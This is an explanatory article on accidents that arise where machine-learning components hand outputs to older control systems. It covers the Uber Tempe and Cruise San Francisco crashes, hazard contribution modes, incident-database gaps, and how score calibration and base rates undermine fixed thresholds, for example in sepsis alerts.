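# Safety failures at the handoff between AI components and older automated systems

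## How a working model and a working control system can fail together

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include the object classifier in a self-driving car, a program that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand, and a model that reads news for a trading firm. Learned components often pass their output to an older system, meaning control software, equipment or a written procedure that was designed without the learned component in mind. The handoff is the point where the learned component's output becomes the older system's input. The receiver is whatever takes the output at that point, which may be software, a device or a person working through a checklist.

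Accidents can begin at a handoff even when both sides work as built. Usually, the receiving system relies on a hidden assumption about its input, one that no specification states and that the learned component does not satisfy. Safety engineers knew of such accidents long before machine learning became common. Leveson, a software-safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes reliability engineering, which concentrates on accidents in which a component fails, from system safety, which deals with a broader class of accidents. Machine learning introduces more hidden assumptions because developers can specify so little about what a learned component will output.

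### What crosses the handoff

Most learned components output either a class label ("pedestrian", "stop sign") or a number, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). They often include a measure of uncertainty, usually a probability for each label or a spread around the number. Some systems turn these outputs into a recommendation, such as a heading to fly or an order to place.

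Engineers designed most older systems around simpler sources. A temperature sensor in a chemical plant commonly reports over a pair of wires, as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. Each current stands for one temperature, the same temperature gives the same current from day to day, and a reading of zero points to a broken wire or a dead sensor. The controller thus gets a signal with a fixed meaning, a known range, repeatable behaviour and a way to indicate failure.

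A classifier's output can look as orderly as a conventional component's but come with fewer guarantees. The National Academies observe that a conventional component has a written functional specification, while a learned one has a set of training data. "Pedestrian" therefore means something like "similar to what annotators marked as a pedestrian", including the annotators' mistakes. The output is a probability between 0 and 1, and no value in that range indicates a fault. A model that has stopped learning returns the same output for an identical input, but a moving camera hardly ever delivers an identical image. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a detector that recognizes a stop sign until the image tilts slightly or the light fades.

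Failure signals are the weakest point. The National Academies warn that existing methods have difficulty determining whether the training data covers a new input. A plain classifier keeps producing labels even outside its operating envelope, the range of conditions for which its developers designed, trained and tested it.

The Academies recommend, as part of their remedy, that each component report calibrated uncertainty, meaning that 99 percent of the events to which it gives a probability of 0.99 should happen. This is sound advice for a new design, but an older receiver with a single yes-or-no input for obstacles cannot accept a probability.

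### An invented example

Suppose a factory fits a camera and a learned person detector to an automatic cart. The cart's twenty-year-old brake controller was designed for a cruder sensor that dropped readings at random, so it checks the last 12 readings and brakes if at least 6 report an obstacle. The factory's safety target allows the cart to miss one person in 10,000 encounters. The detector's specification requires it to find a person in at least 90 percent of images that contain one.

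On paper this works. If each image carries a 10 percent chance of a miss, independent of the others, the cart fails to brake only when 7 or more of the 12 images are misses. The probability of that is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}(0.1)^i(0.9)^{12-i}\approx 5\times 10^{-5}$$

or one encounter in 20,000, which is twice as good as the target.

The misses could instead be clustered. In 99 encounters out of 100, the detector misses 9 percent of images at random. In the remaining one, the person is carrying a large box. Nobody in the training data carried one, and the detector misses every image. Its overall miss rate is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 100 = 9.91 percent, which is within the specification. The controller applies its rule correctly, but the cart fails to brake in about one encounter in 100, a hundred times the allowed rate. The rule depends on misses being independent, which was true of the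 old sensor but is not mentioned in any document.

A better detector may not prevent the collision. Reducing the scattered misses from 9 percent to 1 percent would lower the overall miss rate, the only figure in the specification, to about 2 percent. That is a fivefold improvement, but the cart would still hit the person with the box.

The braking rule and the 10 percent figure come from real engineering work described in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025). The work began with a system that warns an aircraft's crew when they taxi toward a No Entry sign. The safety assessment allowed it to miss a sign in fewer than 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. The system had twelve images of each sign and needed six detections to confirm it. Pai calculated that a miss rate of about 12.4 percent per image would just meet the target, and set the requirement at 10 percent.

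Pai acknowledges that successive frames of the same runway are correlated, so the formula, which assumes independence, does not strictly apply. Pai therefore uses it only to set the requirement, and then verifies the finished component on real, correlated sequences. This seems right as long as someone does the verification. A team that checked only the 90 percent figure would pass the factory's detector. Establishing even that figure takes a lot of data. By Pai's bound, estimating the error rate to within 1.2 percentage points requires at least 26,393 independent images, and twelve frames of one approach do not count as twelve independent images.

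### Why accuracy does not settle safety

An error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, but safety standards for software target failure rates below 10⁻⁹ in critical subsystems. A National Academies report contrasts these figures and calls the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

The contrast is fair as a warning, but the 5 percent is a rate per image, whereas safety targets are usually set per hour or per flight. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) cites one death in 10⁸ hours as the acceptable risk for a truck on a freeway. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and at a 5 percent error rate 1,800 of them get a wrong label, though most of those errors may do no harm. The number of accidents depends heavily on how many readings the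 receiver needs before it acts, how hard it brakes, and what it does when the label changes. The factory's rule turned a 1-in-10 error into a 1-in-20,000 failure, which suggests the gap can be narrowed, but that improvement depended entirely on an assumption about how the errors arrive.

Rare cases tend to occur in clusters. The National Academies explain that statistical learning achieves a low average error partly by sacrificing performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones, so the error rate rises if the rare cases become more frequent. Their example is a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used in a veterans' hospital.

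The National Academies found that much of the machine-learning research community evaluates the model alone, and usually only its accuracy on the task. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark scores, such as AUC ("area under the curve"), and robustness tests describe a component and cannot by themselves establish that the system around it is safe. One of the paper's historical cases is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence. The MAX version differed in important ways, pilots were not told about the differences, and fatal accidents followed.

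*Safety* retells an old illustration of Leveson's that shows how improving a part can make a system more dangerous. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and so is the damage. A thin tank with a relief valve is safer than a thick tank without one. The chapter concludes that engineers can build safe systems from unreliable models by adding such mechanisms around them. Kroll and colleagues are warier of technical additions such as guardrails and filters, and put more weight on who in an organization owns a risk and who can stop a launch. Both would have mattered in the factory. A second sensor might have detected the person with the box, but only if somebody had been responsible for asking what assumptions were built into the old brake controller.

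### Adding to a hazard without failing

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes three separate limits for judging each output of a learned component. The accuracy bound is how close the output must be to a reference value, either the truth or the best available answer, to count as accurate. The requirement is the error beyond which the component has failed. The safety threshold is the point at which the output can push the wider system into a hazardous state. These limits need not fall in a fixed order, so an output can be within the accuracy bound and still cross the safety threshold.

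A model's output can be classified by whether it is accurate and whether it is expected, meaning in line with what developers saw when they validated the model. This gives four hazard contribution modes: expected and accurate, expected with error, unexpected and accurate, and unexpected with error.

The failure modes in which the learned component is accurate are less intuitive. In the expected and accurate mode, for example, a car with a lane-keeping function drives on a road where workers have moved the lanes. Its learned component finds the old line and correctly estimates the distance to it, the steering follows, and the car drifts into the neighbouring lane. For the unexpected and accurate mode, the paper's hypothetical example is a drone that learned to avoid collisions through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outcomes over many trials. Banking left is a legitimate,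 high-scoring way to avoid a collision in many situations. But when another aircraft suddenly appears head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right. If the drone banks left, a human pilot who obeys the rules turns straight into its path.

Whether the component in the lane example made a mistake depends on what it was supposed to detect. It was right if its job was to find painted lines, but wrong if its job was to find the edge of the current lane, since a removed marking no longer marks a lane. The steering software treated the output as the edge of the current lane. Unless somebody wrote down which job the component had, there is no fact about whether the component or the steering software was wrong.

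In the failure modes with error, the output is wrong. A lane boundary may seem farther away than it is because nobody allowed for sensor error. A detector with good average scores may also miss a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, which is the same problem as in the factory.

Failure modes and effects analysis, the usual method for examining components, lists the ways a part can fail and traces the effects, so it can miss a part that works but produces dangerous output. Hazard contribution modes include such a part and leave out failures that threaten nobody. Smith and colleagues expect developers to manage the expected modes largely in advance, through better training data and tests, and to handle unexpected ones through detection and recovery during operation. They present the scheme as a guide to analysis, not a complete list, and they set aside how a component's contribution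 depends on the other components it interacts with, which is most of the problem at a handoff. One attempt to deal with this dependence is to write specifications known as contracts, which pair assumptions about a component's surroundings with guarantees about its behavior when those assumptions hold.

### Labelling the cases

Few accidents with a learned component upstream have had a thorough public investigation, and news reports use the word "AI" loosely. Each case therefore needs a label stating what is known about AI's role.

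A confirmed AI case is an accident or near miss in which an investigation or good documentation shows a learned component upstream. For example, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A conventional precedent has the same kind of handoff fault, but with ordinary software or equipment upstream. The 737 MAX accidents are an example, because flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading. An unresolved or excluded case is an event in which somebody alleged that AI played a part, and that claim is either still open or has been ruled out.

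Precedents show that a mechanism can kill people, but not how often learned components trigger it, so a count that mixed them with confirmed cases would be worthless. Leaving them out, however, would discard most of the good evidence. Editors of incident records face a similar difficulty because public reports often lack technical details. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a classification scheme that addresses this by marking each technical fact as "known" or "potential". Some details can't be recovered, for instance when nobody kept the logs.

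### What the incident records miss

The public AI Incident Database, which volunteers fill mainly with news reports, is a poor source of further confirmed cases. It had reached incident number 1697 by September 2026. Its newest entries then included police officers who misused licence-plate cameras, sexual images that a man allegedly made with AI tools, and an AI medical scribe that reportedly put a false claim of drug use into a patient's record. Of these, only the scribe case looks like a handoff. Entries are also not necessarily confirmed, because the database's definition covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system.

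Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and get that record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. The losses compound, so if half of the events reaching each filter passed it, one in 64 would enter the database.

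Handoff faults are probably missed most often at the second filter. The older system acts last, so the accident looks like a software bug, an operator's error or a bad procedure, and an investigator may never ask where the input came from. Classification does not help much either. The scheme that Paeth and colleagues describe is designed to identify technical causes of failure, so it fits badly with an accident in which every part met its specification. There is also often too little information to tell causes apart. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) warns that two car crashes with different triggers can end up in the same category.

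Other gaps depend on who reports incidents. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the press prefers surprising or controversial events, and only a very small fraction of its coverage, almost all in English, reaches the database. Power grids and telephone networks rarely produce such stories. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) attributes underreporting in critical infrastructure to general-purpose, voluntary databases. Component suppliers can also be left out. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links each incident only to the provider and deployer of the whole AI system, though its results did not change when component suppliers were also counted.

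Laws on reporting AI incidents do little to fill this gap. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that nothing requires the authorities to publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only the most serious incidents at a handful of frontier developers. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports.

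None of this shows how many handoff accidents are missing from the databases. The databases also overcount, and the largest, the OECD's monitor, sometimes splits one event into several entries. But some near misses don't appear even in the machine's own logs. Dietterich describes an automated car whose rules require it to stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way. The car's software measures a distance of more than two metres and records no problem.

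## Labels that rule-based software takes as fact

The classifier in a self-driving car relabels every nearby object many times a second, and an object's label can change between frames even when the object has not. For example, a person wheeling a bicycle may look like a pedestrian from one angle and a cyclist from another. The software that plans the car's movements often uses rules that depend on the label, such as that a vehicle will probably continue along its lane or that a traffic cone will stay where it is. This software may have no rule for a label that is uncertain or has just changed, so it applies the rules for the latest label as if that label were certain.

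How much harm a flickering label does depends on how the receiving system handles the change. Suppose planning software needs ten consecutive camera images with the same label before it can estimate where an object is heading. If the classifier mislabels 10 images out of 100 in one unbroken run, it interrupts the estimate once. If the same 10 errors fall on every tenth image, the software never receives ten matching labels in a row and never gets an estimate. The factory cart's brake controller had the opposite weakness, tolerating scattered errors but failing when they were consecutive.

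The two best-documented examples are road crashes, included here because investigators published the whole chain from the model's output to the car's movement. Both are confirmed AI cases, but Uber and Cruise wrote most of the rules for their own classifiers, so the software that received the labels was usually hand-written and the same age as the model, not an older system. The exception is the Volvo braking equipment in the Uber car.

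### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 45 mph through Tempe, Arizona, with a human operator behind the wheel. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board obtained the car's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of the labels the system gave her.

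Uber's software labeled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or, if it could not identify the object, "other". It predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane generally got the goal of continuing along that lane. An "other" object got no goal. The software treated it as stationary and did not count it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk also got no goal, but the software could still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed, as long as the label "pedestrian" persisted.

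Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it could no longer calculate the object's direction of travel, even after following it for seconds. The timeline shows how this affected the woman's predicted path. All the labels after the first came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
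|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
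| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

She was walking steadily from left to right, which none of these predictions showed. Whenever a label lasted long enough for the software to build up a little history, the goal attached to "vehicle" or "bicycle" pointed her predicted path straight up the road. At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer to the right of her, expecting her to stand still. She was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

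If the software had kept the pedestrian's past positions, those alone would probably have revealed her crossing early enough for the car to stop, though only just. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and also limited how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, a stop from the car's speed takes about 42 metres, so the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact. By then lidar had been detecting her for three seconds, long enough for someone at an ordinary walking pace to cover about 4 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. This rough calculation ignores any delay in the brakes, which would have left less time.

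Once the software had recognized the emergency, it held back its braking for one more second. Uber called this "action suppression". It applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking beyond the limits, and gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. Uber's rules accepted every new label immediately but treated the resulting alarm as possibly false. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which could have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The operator got no alert when the second began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, braking within the limits could not prevent the collision. For that situation, the design prescribed an audible alert and a gradual slowdown, and ruled out maximum braking just to reduce the force of the impact.

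The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to assign priority if both systems sent it braking commands. This lack of a priority rule is a handoff fault in the strict sense, because the module's designers had assumed a single source of automatic braking.

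Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the range for which Volvo's pedestrian detection worked. The incompatibility was fixable. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on priorities for the two braking systems, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

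The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone as the probable cause, not the system's handling of labels. She had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its force. The board listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors. It also found that Uber had not managed the risk from a known type of limitation, the system's inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path.

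### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her in front of an empty robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, ran over her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the crash for Cruise, which released a redacted version of the analysis as an appendix to a law firm's report (Cruise, 2024). Exponent states that a deep-learning model predicted how people and vehicles would move, but the redactions cover much of the description of how the car detected and tracked them. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in the two reports.

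The robotaxi's software had tracked the woman for about 36 seconds and correctly labelled her a pedestrian. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and within a second of that first collision the label and the track became intermittent. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The software commanded braking half a second after she landed, when it detected "occupied space" ahead without reliably identifying what filled it. Exponent calculated that braking at the moment she landed would just have avoided contact, although a human driver would probably have been too slow.

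The dragging resulted from the software's response to the collision. After any collision, it used a set of rules to choose its response. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the federal road-safety regulator, the choice depended on who or what else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

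The rules counted anything other than a motor vehicle or a large object as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle, even if the software could not classify it. Exponent therefore ruled out the flickering label as a factor in the response after the collision.

The software got the location of the impact wrong. It estimated whether the car had been hit at the front, rear, left or right from the tracked object's position just before contact. The woman was so low and close that the lidar sensors detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car, so the software classified the collision as a side impact.

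A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The side impact triggered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the lane farthest from the centre of the road and stops. That rule should have been harmless because the robotaxi was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software calculated that the car still had to move.

The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and moved again about a twentieth of a second later, reaching 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them.

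The woman's body made one of the car's wheels slip, and a check on the wheels detected the mismatch in their rotation. This put the car into a fault state that required it to stop, and it came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Koopman reads the reports as indicating that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two grounds: the pull-over had increased the risk of further injury, and Cruise had not disclosed the pull-over at its first meeting with the agency.

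Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless vehicles. It estimated in the recall report that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total before the crash, so ordinary driving could easily have failed to reveal the fault. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had opened an investigation two weeks after the crash. It closed the investigation because of the recall, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which also notes that Cruise had since gone out of business.

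### Separating model error from handoff error

*When AI Leaves the Screen, the Stakes Change* (2026), a Claims Journal commentary for insurers, observes that the Cruise failure "did not sit neatly inside the AI". The published records allow a more exact division between the AI and the system that received its output. One test is whether a different receiving system would have prevented the harm, given the same output.

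In Tempe, the classifier made the model errors. It never labelled the woman a pedestrian and could not settle on any other label. The handoff errors were in the rules that used those labels. They discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and predicted that anything labelled a bicycle would follow its lane. Software that kept her earlier positions would probably have braked in time, even with the same unstable labels. The two kinds of error overlap slightly, because the NTSB attributes even the missing "pedestrian" label to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from crosswalks.

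In San Francisco, the tracking software lost the woman's position and then placed her beside the car. This model error was one of perception, whichever parts of the software were learned. The handoff error was that the collision rules treated this position as fact, although the track had been unreliable for about two seconds. The mislabelled lane was a mistake in the map data. If the software receiving the same bad track had kept the car stopped, it would have prevented the dragging, but not the initial impact.

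Even with the rules unchanged, a steady "pedestrian" label in Tempe would have allowed the software to predict the crossing, and an accurate position in San Francisco would have produced an emergency stop. In both crashes, fixing either the AI's output or the rules would probably have been enough. This makes it hard to assign a single cause, but it also means that engineers can make these systems safer without waiting for a perfect classifier.

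### What a different receiver would have done

Uber's later software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber replayed the Tempe sensor data through this version and reported to the NTSB that the car would have labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result is encouraging but does not isolate the effect of keeping earlier positions, because Uber had also changed other things. The new version also labelled the woman correctly, so the replay did not test how the new rules would have handled the original software's repeated label changes.

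In San Francisco, a robotaxi's software tracked a pedestrian until another car hit her a few feet away, then lost track of her. Seconds later, the robotaxi ran into something it could not identify. Koopman argues that this sequence made it likely that the object was the pedestrian, and that the robotaxi should not have moved again without approval from the remote staff.

Accepting "unknown" as an input helps only if the receiving software has a safe rule for it. Uber's software had such a class, "other", but assumed that objects in it would not move. A safer rule would have allowed for movement in any direction, including into the car's lane. Cruise's rules handled unidentified objects more safely, by treating them as people. But the published text lists only four options for the place of impact, and none of them is "undetermined". With that option, the software could have defaulted to staying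 put. Cruise reported that its revised software would have remained stationary, but described the remedy only as an update to the collision detection software.

Both companies had reasons for their rules. A robotaxi that stops in place after every scrape blocks the road, and Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis influenced Cruise's preference for pulling over. Uber meant its one-second delay to prevent needless emergency braking. It later removed the delay and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about faster roads.

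Keeping an object's history has its own risk. In an earlier recall notice, from 2023, Cruise described a robotaxi that ran into the back of an articulated bus. The software had predicted the bus's movement from its front section, which was by then hidden from view, and the car braked too late. A receiver that stores objects' past positions also needs a rule for when to stop relying on them.

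## Scores and thresholds: when a number changes its meaning

Many learned components output a score, which the older system turns into an action by comparing it with a fixed threshold. Hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, work this way. When a patient's score passes the threshold, an alert prompts staff to consider treatment. These alerts used to rely on simple clinical rules, which learned models have begun to replace, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. One widely used model comes from Epic, a supplier of medical-record software.

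A threshold is meaningful only for the model that produces the scores. Epic recommended a threshold of 6 for the first version of its model and suggested 25 for initial tests of the second. The second version's scores run from 0 to 100, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that they are not probabilities. Each hospital chooses its own threshold after local testing. That threshold can become wrong even if no one changes it, because the patients or the model may change.

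### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Suppose a false alarm costs $C_{FA}$, a miss costs $C_{miss}$, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the target is present with probability $p$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$ and not acting has an expected cost of $p\,C_{miss}$. Acting is at least as cheap when $(1-p)\,C_{FA} \le p\,C_{miss}$, which rearranges to

$$p \ge p^* = \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_{miss}}$$

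*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general formula for the threshold $p^*$ that also counts the costs of correct decisions. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, $p^*$ is 0.01, and the system should act once the probability reaches 1 percent.

The derivation uses the true probability, but the receiver has only a score $s$. Let $c(s)$ be the fraction of cases with score $s$ in which the target is present. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, proved that the best rule based on the score alone is to act when $c(s) \ge p^*$. A receiver that acts when $s \ge p^*$ follows this rule at every possible threshold only if the score is calibrated, meaning $c(s) = s$.

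Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that scores can be badly wrong without affecting the decisions of a receiver with a single threshold, provided that the true frequency is above $p^*$ for scores above the threshold and below $p^*$ for scores below it. Where this condition fails, each wrong decision adds an expected cost of $(C_{FA}+C_{miss})\,|c(s)-p^*|$. In the example above, suppose the target is present in only 0.5 percent of the cases that score 0.02. The receiver acts on all of them, which adds an expected cost of half a false alarm per case.

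Engineers can correct the score or move the threshold to the score at which $c(s)$ equals $p^*$. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that the two repairs give the same decisions as long as $c(s)$ never falls as the score rises, and both require an estimate of $c(s)$. In an older system, the choice may depend on which parts engineers can change. If the threshold is in certified equipment that nobody may modify, engineers must correct the score on the model's side.

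Neither repair can distinguish between cases that have the same score. The factory's detector might give the same low score to an empty aisle and to a person carrying a large box. Even if the score were calibrated on average over both cases, any threshold that stopped the cart for the person would also stop it for the empty aisle.

### Measuring and correcting calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts $N$ predictions into $B$ bins by the model's confidence in its top label, compares the average confidence in each bin with the fraction that were correct, and averages the gaps:

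$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(S_b)-\mathrm{conf}(S_b)\bigr|$$

Here $S_b$ is the set of predictions in bin $b$. An error of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 5 percentage points on average. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that the result depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. A useless model can also score perfectly by giving every case the same probability, equal to the overall frequency. In addition, the measure averages over all scores, while the behaviour of a receiver with a fixed threshold depends on the few scores near that threshold.

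Temperature scaling is the simplest common correction. A classifier computes a raw number $z_k$ for each label and converts these numbers into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides them all by a constant $T$:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Engineers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled examples kept out of training. A $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident. If the raw numbers for two labels differ by 4, raising $T$ from 1 to 2 lowers the top probability from 0.98 to 0.88. The top label stays the same, so the accuracy does too. But a receiver with a threshold of 0.95 would have acted before the correction but not after it. A team that improves a model's calibration therefore has to tell whoever set the threshold.

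### Calibration when conditions change

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time were systematically overconfident, and proposed temperature scaling as a fix. Two years later, Ovadia and colleagues found that this fix often failed when the inputs differed even moderately from the training data. Minderer and colleagues then reported that newer image models were both more accurate and better calibrated, which suggested the problem might fade.

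In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer image classifiers tended to be underconfident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, had a calibration error of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. When the researchers corrupted the images with noise, blur and similar damage, the newer models' calibration error without temperature scaling fell, because their accuracy dropped towards their low confidence. At the two heaviest levels of damage, temperature scaling raised the calibration error of another of the models, EVA, by 0.018 and 0.034, probably because it removed underconfidence that would have offset the drop in accuracy.

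Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found much larger errors in satellite-image classification. They tested 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained networks, each with a simple classifier on top. On clear images, average accuracy was 84 percent and calibration error was typically below 0.04. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, accuracy fell to 15 percent and calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, nearly all from overconfidence. Unsurprisingly, temperature scaling fitted on clear images could not counteract this, because the models had so little calibration error on those images. Good calibration on clear images also did not predict which models would stay calibrated under cloud.

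The clouds were synthetic, and full cover is an extreme test. Still, the two studies together make a fixed safety margin on the threshold hard to defend, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the model and the conditions. Sending low-confidence cases to a person, a common precaution, would have caught few of the errors under the heaviest cloud, because the models' confidence scores stayed high when they were wrong.

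### The same detector with rare targets

A threshold can also fail when the model and the appearance of its inputs stay the same and only the frequency of targets changes. Imagine a parcel depot where a learned detector scores X-ray images for lithium batteries, and an older conveyor gate diverts any parcel that scores 0.5 or more. At this threshold the detector finds 90 percent of the batteries and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of other parcels. By Bayes' rule, if a fraction $\pi$ of parcels contain a battery, the probability that an alarm is correct is

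$$P(\text{battery}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.01\,(1-\pi)}$$

The depot serves an electronics retailer, and one parcel in 10 contains a battery. The company then installs the same equipment at a depot that handles mostly documents, where one parcel in 10,000 contains a battery.

| Per 100,000 parcels | Electronics depot | Document depot |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels with a battery | 10,000 | 10 |
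| Correct alarms | 9,000 | 9 |
| False alarms | 900 | 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 9% | 99% |

The detector performs equally well at both depots by the figures in its specification. The gate's threshold and the staffing of the inspection room behind it depend on a hidden assumption.

Elkan proves a theorem for correcting a probability when the base rate changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. In terms of odds, $p/(1-p)$, it amounts to

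$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If the scores were calibrated at the electronics depot, a score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of a battery there but a 0.8 percent chance at the document depot. To keep diverting only parcels that are more likely than not to contain a battery, the gate at the document depot would need a threshold of 0.9991, which a gate with a two-digit setting could not store. The correction also works only if parcels with batteries look the same at both depots, and parcels without them do too.

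The accuracy of alerts from Epic's sepsis model also depends on the base rate. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two US emergency departments in 2023. At the recommended threshold of 6 and within a six-hour window for sepsis, the model raised no alert in 95.3 percent of the cases without sepsis, but only 7.6 percent of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that about 2.6 percent of cases counted as sepsis. At a base rate of 20 percent, the same error rates would have made 44 percent of the alerts correct. The narrow window makes the model look worse, since 31 percent of the visits with an alert involved sepsis at some point. The model also missed most sepsis cases within the window, which a low base rate does not explain.

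Gun detection in schools involves far rarer targets. In Baltimore County, Maryland, Omnilert's software examines video from more than 7,000 school cameras and sends detections above a set threshold to human reviewers. If each camera produced one false alarm a year, the reviewers would see about 19 false alarms a day and almost certainly no real gun. In October 2025 police allegedly detained four teenagers at gunpoint over a bag of crisps, although the alert had already been cancelled, as Matthews reports in *What is Omnilalert?* (2026). The students sued in November 2026, and the case is unresolved. If their account is right, the handoff failed a second time when the cancellation did not stop the police response. Base rates matter equally to air-defence crews, who may have to find one hostile aircraft among many friendly ones.

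The number of alerts can also drift while the base rate stays the same. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* tracked alerts for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at fixed thresholds. At one hospital, alerts and false alarms gradually increased over the years, although the conditions remained about as common and the models ranked patients about as well. This was probably because staff were recording more observations per patient. A second hospital had no such increase.

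Sudden changes are easier to notice but can be just as hard to explain. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported getting too many. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate. But many of those patients were gravely ill, so the alerts may have been correct and still too many for a short-staffed ward to handle.

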